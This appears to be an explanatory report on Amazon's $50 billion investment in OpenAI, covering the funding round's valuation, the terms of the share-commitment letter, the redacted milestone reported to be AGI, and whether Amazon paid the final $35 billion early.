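# Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI: the payments, the 5% stake and the cloud agreement

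## The companies, the funding round and the terms needed to follow the deal

Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud computing company, has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, the company that develops ChatGPT, in a deal announced by the two companies on 27 February 2026. On 31 July Amazon disclosed to the US securities regulator that it had paid the full amount: $15 billion in the first quarter of the year, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. News outlets reported this widely in early August, often adding that Amazon now owned about 5% of OpenAI; Mwachia (2026), in *Amazon Deepens AI Bet with $50 Billion OpenAI Investment*, wrote of "an estimated 5% equity stake". The $50 billion figure is better established than the 5% because Amazon reported it in a filing for which it is legally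 answerable. The 5% comes from the Financial Times, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon declined to comment on the size of its holding, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report.

### OpenAI and Amazon Web Services

Amazon's shares are in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is an American form of for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI took this form in October 2025, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through its right to appoint the board, though other owners hold most of the shares. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported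 revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users.

OpenAI is also a private company, meaning its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. It had been expected to hold an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on an exchange, in 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in November that OpenAI had postponed the plan. A private company has no daily share price, so estimates of OpenAI's value have to start from what investors last agreed to pay for new shares. Public knowledge of who owns the company depends largely on what the owners disclose.

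Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power, storage and software from its own data centres, and customers pay for what they use. Its Bedrock service gives customers access to AI models from several developers, and it designs Trainium chips for training and running such models. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $200.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting its North American and international segments leaves $42.2 billion for AWS, about a fifth of the total. Amazon gives an annual rate of roughly $169 billion for AWS, whose sales were growing by 37%. According to Tom's Hardware, AWS had about 30% of the world cloud market at the time of the February announcement, compared with about 20% for Microsoft's Azure and 13% for Google Cloud.

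OpenAI was an AWS customer before Amazon became one of its shareholders. In November 2025, it signed a seven-year contract to buy $38 billion of cloud services from AWS (RTÉ, 2025). On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that they were expanding the contract by $100 billion over eight years and that AWS would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage teams of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026).

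### How the round grew from $110 billion to $122 billion

A private company usually raises money in a funding round, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. The price is based on a valuation of the whole company, which can be stated as its value before or after the new money arrives. Suppose a bakery chain has 800 shares, and a new investor agrees with the owners that the business is worth $8 million. This is the pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth $10,000. The investor pays $2 million for 200 new shares. The post-money valuation is $10 million, because the company now also has the investor's $2 million in the bank. The investor owns 200 of 1,000 shares, or 20%, which is also $2 million divided by $10 million. A common mistake is to divide by the pre-money valuation, which would give 25%.

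OpenAI announced its round in February at $110 billion. Amazon was to provide $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal*. On those figures the post-money valuation would have been $840 billion. Later reports give $852 billion, and the reason is that the round stayed open for another month. OpenAI closed it on 31 March with $122 billion of committed capital:

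$730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

The figures add up exactly, which implies that the investors who joined in March bought on February's terms. OpenAI had sold more shares, but investors had not raised their valuation of the existing business.

The extra $12 billion came from a broader group of investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) still put the three largest contributions at $50 billion, $30 billion and $30 billion on 1 April. OpenAI named two dozen other institutions, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the fund managers BlackRock and Fidelity, along with its long-standing partner Microsoft. It also raised over $3 billion from individuals through their banks, so the institutions and Microsoft together must have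 supplied less than $9 billion. These figures exclude a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which OpenAI enlarged at the same time, because it is borrowing.

OpenAI's announcement described the $122 billion as "committed". Amazon had promised $35 billion of its $50 billion subject to conditions, and had paid none of that part by the end of March. OpenAI can therefore have received at most $87 billion of the total by the day the round closed. The $852 billion valuation included the conditional $35 billion, which Amazon might never have had to pay. Reports that OpenAI "raised" $122 billion in March leave out that some of the money was conditional and unpaid.

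The two companies also defined the round differently. In Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the $15 billion is part of OpenAI's "current funding round", while the $35 billion is "separate from and in addition to" it. OpenAI counted both amounts as part of the round. Amazon's part in the round may therefore be given as either $15 billion or $50 billion, but the total investment is the same.

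SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026) called the round the largest in Silicon Valley's history. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, and in March 2025 it announced a further $40 billion at $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Amazon's $50 billion alone is more than those two rounds combined. The $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion raised in the 2026 round, so the change in OpenAI's value over the year after the 2025 round is the rise from $300 billion to $730 billion, its valuation before the new money.

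### Preferred stock, tranches and dilution

Amazon bought Series C preferred stock, one class of OpenAI's shares. Common stock is the ordinary kind, which founders and employees typically hold and the public buys on an exchange. Preferred stock carries additional rights. In private companies, these usually include a claim to be repaid first, which matters when the company does badly. Suppose the bakery investor holds preferred shares with a right to recover the $2 million before anyone else receives anything. If a buyer takes over the whole chain for only $5 million, the investor collects $2 million instead of the $1 million that 20% of the common stock would have brought. If the buyer pays $20 million, the investor does better to convert the preferred shares into common stock and take 20%, or $4 million.

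Amazon's preferred shares will convert to common stock if OpenAI completes an IPO or another event that lets shareholders exchange their shares for cash, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a summary of Amazon's July filing. After an IPO, Amazon expects a customary lock-up period, during which existing shareholders may not sell. Securities law would still restrict Amazon's sales after the lock-up ends.

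A tranche is one instalment of an investment that the investor pays in parts. If the bakery investor pays $600,000 at first and $1.4 million a year later, at the same price per share, the first tranche buys 60 shares. These are 7% of the 860 shares then in existence, and the holding reaches 20% only with the second payment. An investor who has promised money does not yet own the shares it will buy. Amazon's promise had two parts, $15 billion and $35 billion, and 张 accordingly describes an investment in two stages. The payments themselves fell into three reporting periods, because Amazon spread the $35 billion over the second quarter and the weeks after it:

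$13.7 billion + $21.3 billion = $35 billion

Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage when the company issues new shares to others. If the bakery chain sells 250 new shares to someone else for $12,000 each a year after the first investment, it will have 1,250 shares in total. The first investor's 200 shares will then be 16% of the company instead of 20%. A smaller percentage does not necessarily mean a loss, since the value of those shares will have risen from $2 million to $2.4 million.

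The 2026 round reduced the percentages held by OpenAI's older shareholders in the same way. Once investors had paid everything they had committed, the old shares made up $730 billion of an $852 billion company, or 86%. A holder with 10% beforehand who bought nothing would have ended with about 8.6%, leaving aside any shares OpenAI issued for other reasons, such as employees' pay. In November 2026 OpenAI took in $11 billion of new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Amazon is now an existing shareholder, and new shares lower the percentage of any existing shareholder who does not buy enough of them to keep up.

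### Where the public information comes from

OpenAI is private, so it does not publish the regular financial reports that US law requires of listed companies. Amazon does, and most of what outsiders know about the deal comes from two kinds of report it files with the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

An 8-K is a report on a single important event, such as a takeover, the departure of a chief executive or a major contract. Amazon filed one on 27 February, the day it signed with OpenAI. It attached the equity commitment letter, with some confidential passages removed. This is the contract in which Amazon agreed to buy the further $35 billion of shares. Amazon also disclosed, but did not attach, a joint collaboration agreement under which AWS and Amazon itself would gain services that use OpenAI's models.

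The 10-Q is a company's quarterly report, which contains its accounts for the three months and notes that give further detail. In *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Calcbench, a firm that sells data drawn from company filings, examined the 10-Q that Amazon filed on 30 April. It found the OpenAI investment in the notes, in a passage on "Non-Marketable Securities", meaning holdings with no public market. The passage divided the $50 billion reported in February into $15 billion already invested and $35 billion that still depended on conditions.

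A 10-Q can also include important events that happen between the end of the quarter and the filing date. Amazon disclosed the last $21.3 billion this way on 31 July, in its report on the three months to 30 June. Counting only the payments made by the end of June gives $28.7 billion, which might suggest that Amazon still owed the rest.

### Timeline, November 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
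|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | OpenAI signs a seven-year, $38 billion contract for AWS cloud services | RTÉ |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI launches Frontier | InfoQ |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI announces a $110 billion round; Amazon agrees to invest $50 billion | InfoQ; Amazon |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI closes the round at $122 billion; Amazon's first $15 billion falls due | OpenAI; Amazon |
| April 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiate their cloud contract | 张 |
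| April to June 2026 | Amazon invests a further $13.7 billion | PYMNTS |
| 31 July 2026 | Amazon discloses that it has invested the remaining $21.3 billion since 30 June | PYMNTS |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI has received about $11 billion of a new round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | 凤凰网 |

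## What Amazon had promised to pay, and what could force it to

Amazon promised the $50 billion under two agreements. It was to buy the first $15 billion of shares on 31 March 2026, subject to closing conditions that it did not list in its 8-K. It promised the other $35 billion in a signed commitment letter, which is public as Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026).

A clause let Amazon buy the $35 billion of shares whenever it chose, without waiting for a milestone. Meeting the milestones would let OpenAI require Amazon to buy them. The companies left Amazon's option out when they described the investment publicly. In their joint announcement, they said the money would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC (2026) the same morning that it would come "when certain milestones are met".

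### Two purchases at the same price

The initial purchase was for 21,812,252 shares and the commitment was for another 50,895,254, all of them Series C preferred stock. The letter refers to the price per share without giving it in dollars, because the definition is in a separate purchase agreement that Amazon did not attach to its 8-K. But the letter does give the exact size of the commitment, $34,999,999,447.98, and the price follows from that:

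$34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 shares = $687.69 a share

The initial purchase works out at the same price:

$15,000,000,000 ÷ 21,812,252 shares = $687.69 a share

The total is $552.02 short of $35 billion because the share price does not divide evenly into that amount, as GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* explained. The letter rules out fractional shares, and one more whole share would have taken the total over $35 billion.

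In February 2026, Amazon fixed the price of shares that it might not buy until the end of 2028. If OpenAI had later sold stock to other investors at $900 a share, Amazon could still have bought at $687.69. If the value had fallen to $500, Amazon could have held back unless one of the triggers obliged it to buy at $687.69. Under the letter, the price can change only for events such as a stock split. In a two-for-one split, Amazon would buy twice as many shares at half the price. Amazon had paid by July 2026, but it did not need to pay that early to secure the price.

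Section 3 of the letter removed another possible disadvantage of waiting. A "conversion price" determines how many common shares each preferred share converts into, and investors often negotiate a clause that lowers this price if the company later sells stock more cheaply. Suppose an investor pays $100 each for 90 preferred shares, which at first convert into 90 common shares. The company then sells new stock at $60, and the clause lowers the conversion price from $100 to $90. The preferred shares now convert into 100 common shares, which makes up for part of the investor's loss. Under the letter, the shares Amazon had not yet bought would receive any adjustment of this kind that other Series C shares received.

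### When Amazon could buy and when it had to

Section 1.3 of the letter sets the payment dates. At each payment, which the contract calls a "closing", Amazon sends the money and OpenAI issues the shares.

Before a listing, Amazon could buy the shares all at once or in any number of instalments of any size, by sending OpenAI a written notice each time, which could be an email. Each purchase would close on the sixth business day after the notice. Had Amazon sent a notice on Monday 1 June 2026, for instance, it would have paid on Tuesday 9 June. OpenAI could delay a closing by up to 20 more business days, but only for reasonable regulatory reasons.

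The milestone trigger, which the letter calls the "Mandatory Funding Event", would have required Amazon to buy every remaining share. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to complete the purchase. A late notice would have postponed the payment by the same number of days without cancelling it. Five business days is a short deadline for a payment of up to $35 billion, though Amazon (2026) reported $101.8 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of March, after it had paid the first $15 billion.

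The listing trigger left more time. A company preparing an IPO in the United States can first file its S-1 registration document confidentially, so that the regulator can review it before the public sees it. Once OpenAI had done this, it had to notify Amazon, and it had to do so at least six weeks before it expected the listing to take place. Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares on the later of two dates:

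- four weeks after OpenAI's notice
- five business days after OpenAI filed an S-1 publicly

Suppose OpenAI had given notice on Tuesday 1 September 2026, so that four weeks ended on 29 September. If OpenAI had made its S-1 public on 14 September, five business days would have ended on 21 September, and Amazon would have paid on the 29th. If the S-1 had become public on 28 September, Amazon would have paid five business days later, on 5 October. In both cases the money would have arrived before the listing, which could not be expected before 13 October.

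Amazon described this trigger less exactly in its 8-K and again in its quarterly report of 30 April. It wrote that it had to buy the shares upon OpenAI "consummating" an IPO or a direct listing in the United States. (In a direct listing, existing shares begin to trade without the usual sale of new ones through banks.) Under the letter, Amazon's obligation began when OpenAI gave notice, weeks before any listing. The published text has no clause that would return the money if OpenAI then called off the listing.

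### The conditions for a closing

Even after a trigger occurred, Amazon could refuse to buy shares until OpenAI met all the conditions that Section 2.1 sets for every closing. Several are standard in share purchases. OpenAI's statements about itself in the purchase agreement had to be substantially true, OpenAI had to have kept its promises to Amazon, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify both. OpenAI also could not be in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding.

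The purchase also depended on Amazon getting the legally required regulatory approvals and on no law or court order forbidding it. If the approvals were late, Amazon would pay five business days after they arrived. If the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, it had to buy those and remain committed to buying the rest.

Another condition was that OpenAI had not signed an agreement to sell the whole company. Amazon's price was fixed at $687.69 a share, so if a buyer had offered $500, OpenAI could not have made Amazon pay the higher price. If the offer had been $900, Amazon could have waived the condition and bought the stock, because the conditions in section 2.1 are for its benefit. In that case, the letter required OpenAI to give Amazon at least seven business days' notice before it expected the sale to close, and Amazon's purchase had to close at least two business days before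 the sale.

The remaining three conditions are the hardest to assess because Amazon blacked out their text. One concerns "Specified Events" and two come under the heading "Commercial Agreements". Other clauses show that a specified event suspended Amazon's duty to pay. If the event ended, Amazon would have had to pay within five business days, provided OpenAI met every other condition at that time. The heading "Commercial Agreements" suggests that Amazon's duty to invest depended on the companies' cloud or distribution contracts, but the public text does not show how.

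OpenAI did not have to issue shares unless Amazon had complied with the letter and with part of a separate "Investment Letter" of the same date, which Amazon did not publish. The two companies could agree in writing to change any term or the closing date.

### The guarantee, and what OpenAI could do if Amazon refused

The buyer named in the letter is Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, a wholly owned Nevada subsidiary of Amazon. Large companies often hold investments through subsidiaries, but doing so creates a risk for the other party. A subsidiary's creditors can normally claim only what the subsidiary owns, and this one might have owned very little.

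Amazon.com, Inc., the listed parent company, therefore guaranteed the whole obligation. This was a guarantee "of payment", so OpenAI could have demanded the money from the parent without first suing the subsidiary. The guarantee would have held even if the subsidiary had gone bankrupt. The parent also confirmed that its assets were worth more than the commitment and that it would have the funds available at each closing.

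If Amazon had refused to make a required payment, OpenAI could have asked a Delaware court to order it to buy the shares. This remedy is called specific performance, and Amazon agreed in advance not to argue that it was the wrong one. Amazon could have sought the same kind of order if OpenAI had refused to issue the shares, which would have been useful if their value had risen.

The letter caps what either company could recover at the unpaid part of the commitment. After Amazon had paid $10 billion, for example, the cap would have been $25 billion. The cap does not apply to intentional fraud, wilful misconduct or claims under the companies' commercial contracts. Only Amazon was also protected from claims for lost profits or loss of value. If a missed payment had caused OpenAI to abandon a profitable project, Amazon would not have owed OpenAI the profits.

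### Buying after a listing

Amazon would normally have bought all the shares before OpenAI went public. If an approval was missing or a specified event was unresolved, the purchase could have been delayed until afterwards, and Amazon would then have received common stock instead of Series C preferred stock.

The price would have stayed the same. The companies would have calculated the number of shares by dividing the unpaid amount by $687.69 and applying the ratio at which Series C stock converted into common stock at the listing. If $7 billion was still unpaid and each preferred share converted into one common share, Amazon would have received about 10.2 million common shares. Those shares would have been worth about $10.2 billion with the stock trading at $1,000, or about $5.1 billion at $500. In either case, Amazon would have had to pay $7 billion if OpenAI met the conditions.

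### How the commitment could lapse

Without a trigger, Amazon could have bought nothing more and let the commitment run out on 31 December 2028. This end date does not appear in Jassy's phrase about milestones or in the joint announcement's promise of money "in the coming months". Amazon had to invest the $35 billion only if OpenAI met the conditions and either reached the milestone or prepared a listing in time.

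The commitment could have ended sooner in two ways. One was a valid termination of the joint collaboration agreement, the companies' commercial contract on OpenAI's models. GeekWire noted that outsiders cannot tell how either company could terminate that agreement, because it is not public. The other was a specified event that began before OpenAI went public and was still unresolved 12 months after the listing. If OpenAI had gone public in March 2027 and such an event was still unresolved in March 2028, the commitment would have lapsed then.

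A lapse would have ended Amazon's obligation to buy the remaining shares and OpenAI's obligation to sell them. Amazon would have kept the shares it had already bought. Which side lost would have depended on what the remaining shares were worth at the time. If they had been worth $900 each, Amazon would have lost the right to buy them for $687.69. If they had been worth $500, OpenAI would have lost a buyer obliged to pay $687.69. Delay therefore carried some risk for Amazon even though the price could not rise, because its right to buy depended on a commercial contract remaining in force.

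### What Amazon blacked out

US securities rules let a company remove confidential passages from a contract it files. According to a note at the top of the letter, the missing information "is not material", meaning not important to an investor's decision, and is of a kind that Amazon treats as private. "Not material" is a surprising description of an event that could have forced Amazon to pay $35 billion within days, though Amazon did disclose that such an event existed and how much it would have to pay.

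Apart from email addresses, Amazon removed nine passages. The clauses around them give some idea of their purpose.

| What Amazon removed | What the rest of the letter shows |
|---|---|
| Definition of "Mandatory Funding Event", the milestone trigger | OpenAI had to report it within two business days, and Amazon then had to buy all remaining shares |
| The end of the clause on payment after the milestone trigger | It follows the words that oblige Amazon to buy, so it may qualify that duty |
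| Definition of "Specified Event" | OpenAI had to report one within two business days of its senior management learning of it |
| The closing condition on specified events | It could put Amazon's duty to buy on hold |
| Definition of "Specified Event Termination" | A specified event could end, and Amazon's duty could then resume |
| Two closing conditions under "Commercial Agreements" | Amazon could refuse to buy if OpenAI did not meet them |
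| Definition of "Material Breach" | No readable clause uses the defined term, so it presumably belongs to one of the hidden passages |
| Definition of "Specified Regulatory Approval" | Amazon had to have the approvals that applied to a purchase before it closed |

### The reports that the milestone was artificial general intelligence

Many news reports identified the hidden milestone as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The claim goes back to *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, an article by Sri Muppidi, Anissa Gardizy and Aaron Holmes that The Information published on 25 February 2026, two days before the companies signed. It reported that $35 billion of the investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Its sources were three people who had communicated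 with OpenAI executives, and the companies were still negotiating the terms at the time.

Later reports were somewhat less cautious. On the day of the article, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) attributed the claim to The Information and kept the word "could". By 27 February, The Irish Times' *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026) reported as fact that Amazon would invest the $35 billion when OpenAI went public or built AGI. That evening, The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) again credited The Information and called an IPO the more likely of the two.

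Wealth Professional's *OpenAI's mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*, which drew on Financial Times coverage, also gave the condition as an IPO or AGI. It included a definition of AGI from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, that refers to "the majority of economically valuable human work". Friar signed the commitment letter for OpenAI, but her definition does not show that the letter contains the term. By August the description was vaguer. 张's summary of the Financial Times report on the completed investment gave the alternative to a listing as a major technical breakthrough in AI.

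There is some reason to believe the original article, which correctly reported the $15 billion and $35 billion instalments, the listing trigger and the $730 billion valuation before the companies announced them. Sources who knew all this may well have known the milestone too. But the negotiators could have changed the milestone in the last two days, and the article did not mention Amazon's right to buy at any time.

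The published letter neither confirms nor refutes the claim. OpenAI had to report the milestone within two business days, so the event needed an identifiable date. "AGI" in its usual loose sense would not have one, but the companies could have defined it precisely, for example by a test result or a level of profit. Amazon's plural "specified milestones" could mean several requirements or several alternatives. Amazon used the same words in its report of 30 April, again without naming the milestones.

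A remark that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made to CNBC does not show whether the letter contained an AGI clause, though GeekWire took it as a sign that there was none. According to CNBC's full transcript, the interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, had brought up an older agreement with Microsoft in which some terms changed once OpenAI reached AGI. He asked whether the new transactions contained similar "AGI term limits", and Altman answered that OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". A clause that made Amazon pay $35 billion when OpenAI reached AGI would not end the deal, so Altman could have given the same answer even if the letter contained one.

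## When the $35 billion was paid, and whether it was early

Amazon paid the $35 billion in at least two parts between April and July 2026. The contract probably did not require Amazon to pay the $13.7 billion it had invested by the end of June. It is harder to tell whether Amazon chose to pay the other $21.3 billion in July or an undisclosed milestone required it, because the payment would look the same either way.

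### The payments, period by period

Amazon gave the amounts in the quarterly report it filed on 31 July. PYMNTS and 钛媒体 separately summarised the passage and gave the same figures. The share counts follow from the price of $687.69 per share.

| Period in 2026 | Paid in the period | Shares bought | Total paid by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million | $15.0 billion |
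| April to June | $13.7 billion | about 19.9 million | $28.7 billion |
| July | $21.3 billion | about 31.0 million | $50.0 billion |

The rows are accounting periods and do not give the payment dates. Amazon could buy in any number of instalments, so the $13.7 billion and the $21.3 billion may each have been one purchase or several.

Amazon was due to buy the first $15 billion of shares on 31 March, the last day of the first quarter, and it recorded the investment in that quarter, so it almost certainly paid on that day. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, wrote that the $15 billion "went in at signing", and 张 also put the payment in February, but Amazon only signed the agreements that month.

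Amazon probably paid the $13.7 billion in May or June. In its report of 30 April, it disclosed that it had invested $5 billion in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, since the end of March, but it mentioned no new purchase of OpenAI shares. Amazon is unlikely to have reported a payment of $5 billion and left out one of $13.7 billion.

OpenAI received the last of the money in the week before 1 August, according to 张's summary of the Financial Times report, so the final payment probably arrived between 27 and 31 July.

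Some coverage merged these payments into one. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, reported on 1 August that Amazon had transferred the remaining $35 billion ahead of time. A reader could conclude that Amazon had just sent the whole sum. Amazon had paid all of it by 31 July, when it reported the full investment, and had paid 39% of the $35 billion at least a month earlier.

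### OpenAI's confidential IPO filing

On the day of the February announcement, Altman said OpenAI was "open to going public at the right time", GeekWire reported. On 8 June OpenAI filed an S-1 confidentially with the regulator. Amazon paid the $13.7 billion in the same quarter, which might suggest that the filing set off the listing trigger.

OpenAI's confidential filing cannot have forced Amazon to pay the $13.7 billion by 30 June. The filing did not by itself oblige Amazon to buy anything. OpenAI first had to notify Amazon of the planned listing, and Amazon then had at least four weeks to pay. Even if OpenAI had sent its notice on 8 June, Amazon would have had until at least 6 July.

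Whether Amazon paid the $21.3 billion early depends on whether OpenAI had also filed an S-1 publicly, because Amazon had no deadline under the listing trigger until OpenAI did.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an S-1 by 31 July. The document would have revealed its detailed accounts for the first time, and the press would have reported it widely. US rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it begins presenting its shares to investors, so journalists usually treat publication as a sign that a listing is weeks away. At the beginning of August, 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, gave 2027 as the year OpenAI was expected to start the process of going public. "Start" is loose wording, since OpenAI had already filed confidentially, but the summary does not describe a company about to list. In November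 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had postponed its IPO.

OpenAI may not have sent Amazon its six weeks' notice by July. For a listing on 4 January 2027, it could have waited until 23 November 2026.

The listing condition had therefore not yet required Amazon to pay any of the $35 billion. Amazon's filings describe the condition more loosely, as a completed listing, but it was unmet under that description too, because OpenAI had not gone public.

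### What released the money

Reports disagree about whether a milestone triggered the payment. According to 张, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had neither gone public nor reached the milestone, and that Amazon chose to pay anyway. Drecksler wrote that Amazon's filing "doesn't say which milestones released the money", which assumes that some milestone did. According to PYMNTS, The Information was more careful, reporting that Amazon had not specified why it made the remaining investment.

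Drecksler offered no evidence that OpenAI had reached a milestone. He described the $35 billion as money that Amazon would owe once OpenAI either listed or met the milestones, and did not mention that Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it wished. Without that right, a milestone would have been the only explanation for the payment, since OpenAI had not listed.

The Financial Times had better evidence, from people with knowledge of the deal. They said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had changed their cloud contract in April. Amazon's agreement would not have been needed if a milestone had compelled it to pay, so this account supports the view that Amazon paid the whole $35 billion voluntarily.

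The Financial Times's statement that OpenAI had missed the milestone is less secure. The newspaper does not attribute it to the people who described the Microsoft talks. It understood the milestone to be a major technical breakthrough in AI, and its reporters may have concluded that OpenAI had missed it because OpenAI had announced no such breakthrough. If so, their conclusion holds only if they identified the right milestone, and Amazon blacked out the definition.

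Under the contract, Amazon would have owed the whole $35 billion within days if OpenAI had reached the milestone in May or June. Amazon paid $13.7 billion and still had $21.3 billion to pay at the end of the quarter, so the $13.7 billion looks like a voluntary purchase.

This argument does not work for the $21.3 billion, which was all that remained and therefore exactly what Amazon would have owed if OpenAI had reached the milestone in July. For example, if OpenAI had reached it on Monday 20 July and notified Amazon two business days later, on the 22nd, Amazon would have had to pay by Wednesday 29 July. That would fit the amounts Amazon disclosed and the week in which OpenAI reportedly received the last of the money.

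That would require a coincidence, however. If both companies kept to the letter's deadlines, OpenAI would have had to reach the milestone between about 16 and 24 July for a required payment to arrive between 27 and 31 July. The date of a milestone such as a billion weekly ChatGPT users would have been easy to identify, but according to PYMNTS, ChatGPT was still approaching that number on 29 July.

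Even for the $13.7 billion, the contract does not prove that Amazon paid early. The letter's clause on partial closings required Amazon to buy as many shares as the law allowed and leave the rest until later. If OpenAI reached the milestone in May but Amazon then had permission to buy only 19.9 million more shares, Amazon would have paid $13.7 billion for those and $21.3 billion for the others once it had permission. An unresolved "specified event" might have split the purchase in the same way. A legal limit could explain the uneven amount of $13.7 billion, but none of the reports mentions one.

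A second possibility is that the blacked-out text allowed Amazon to pay in instalments. In Amazon's published copy of the letter, the sentence on the milestone trigger continues into a hidden passage right after the words that oblige Amazon to buy all the shares. A right to pay in instalments is not very likely, because Amazon told its shareholders in the 8-K, and again in its April report, that a milestone would oblige it to buy "all remaining Commitment Shares". A hidden right of that kind would have made this summary misleading. The two companies could also have agreed on different payment dates, which the letter permits.

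Amazon probably bought the $13.7 billion of shares by choice. It probably chose to buy the remaining $21.3 billion as well, but that conclusion depends mainly on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources.

### What "early" means here

Darth Sahara described the payment with the Russian word "досрочно", which means ahead of a deadline. Whether Amazon paid early depends on which part of the agreement sets the deadline.

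| Standard | When it required the $35 billion | Payment by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's right to buy at any time | On a date of Amazon's choosing | Neither early nor late |
| Milestone trigger | Five business days after OpenAI's notice | Early, unless OpenAI had reached the milestone |
| Listing trigger | No date yet, without a public S-1 | Early |
| End of the commitment | No duty to pay; the right to buy ended on 31 December 2028 | 29 months before the end |
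| February announcement | "In the coming months" | Within the period announced |

Amazon paid the $35 billion early in the sense that it paid before a listing. Payment in 2026 was not in itself a surprise, because OpenAI and Amazon had announced in February that the money would follow within months. But they had also made the money conditional, so a reader of the announcement would not have expected Amazon to pay before a milestone or a listing.

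### What Amazon gave up by not waiting

An investor with the right to buy shares at a fixed price usually does best to wait, because it earns interest on the money in the meantime and can decline to buy if the shares lose value. If Amazon paid voluntarily, it gave up both advantages.

The interest can be estimated. Amazon has notes listed on the Nasdaq exchange that fall due in 2028 and pay 2.8% a year. If Amazon had kept the $35 billion from 31 July 2026 to 31 December 2028, a period of 29 months, and earned simple interest at that rate, it would have received:

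$35 billion × 2.8% × 29/12 = $2.37 billion

The rate is probably low for borrowing in dollars, because these notes appear to be among those Amazon issued in euros in March 2026. At 4%, the interest would be $3.38 billion. The example also treats the whole amount as paid on 31 July, although Amazon had paid $13.7 billion of it at least a month earlier.

Amazon could not count on keeping the money for 29 months, however, since an IPO would have forced it to pay sooner. If it expected to have to pay at the end of January 2027, waiting would have earned only six months' interest:

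$35 billion × 2.8% × 6/12 = $0.49 billion

OpenAI's confidential filing in June made an early listing more likely, which reduced what Amazon could expect to gain by waiting to pay. The later postponement of the listing increased that expected gain again, but Amazon had already paid.

The right to decline could have been worth more than the interest. If OpenAI's shares had fallen to $500 and neither trigger had occurred by the end of 2028, Amazon could have let the commitment lapse and avoided paying $35 billion for shares worth $25.4 billion, a saving of about $9.6 billion.

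Amazon's second-quarter profit overstates the cash it had to spare. According to *Amazon FY2026 Q2 earnings analysis* (2026), Amazon earned $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of non-operating income. That income came mainly from revaluing its Anthropic stake upward, which brought in no cash. Amazon could still afford the payment, since it reported $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March.

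### Why Amazon may have paid anyway

The only explanation for the timing that comes from people with knowledge of the deal is the change to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Before April, Microsoft had considered legal action over whether OpenAI's agreement with Amazon broke that contract, according to 张's summary. Amazon had good reason to hold back the remaining $35 billion until Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter, because Microsoft might still challenge the cloud business that Amazon expected from the deal.

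The dates fit this account. Amazon reported no further purchase by 30 April, then invested the whole $35 billion within the next three months. The Microsoft contract explains why Amazon did not pay sooner, but not why Amazon bought so soon after OpenAI and Microsoft changed it, when it still had more than two years to do so. The possible reasons for acting in the summer of 2026 are inferences from the contract and OpenAI's finances, and Amazon has not confirmed any of them.

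One is the risk of losing the right to buy. The commitment would have ended at once if either company had validly terminated the joint collaboration agreement. Suppose Amazon expected OpenAI's shares to be worth $900. The right to buy 50.9 million of them at $687.69 would then have been worth:

($900 − $687.69) × 50,895,254 shares = $10.8 billion

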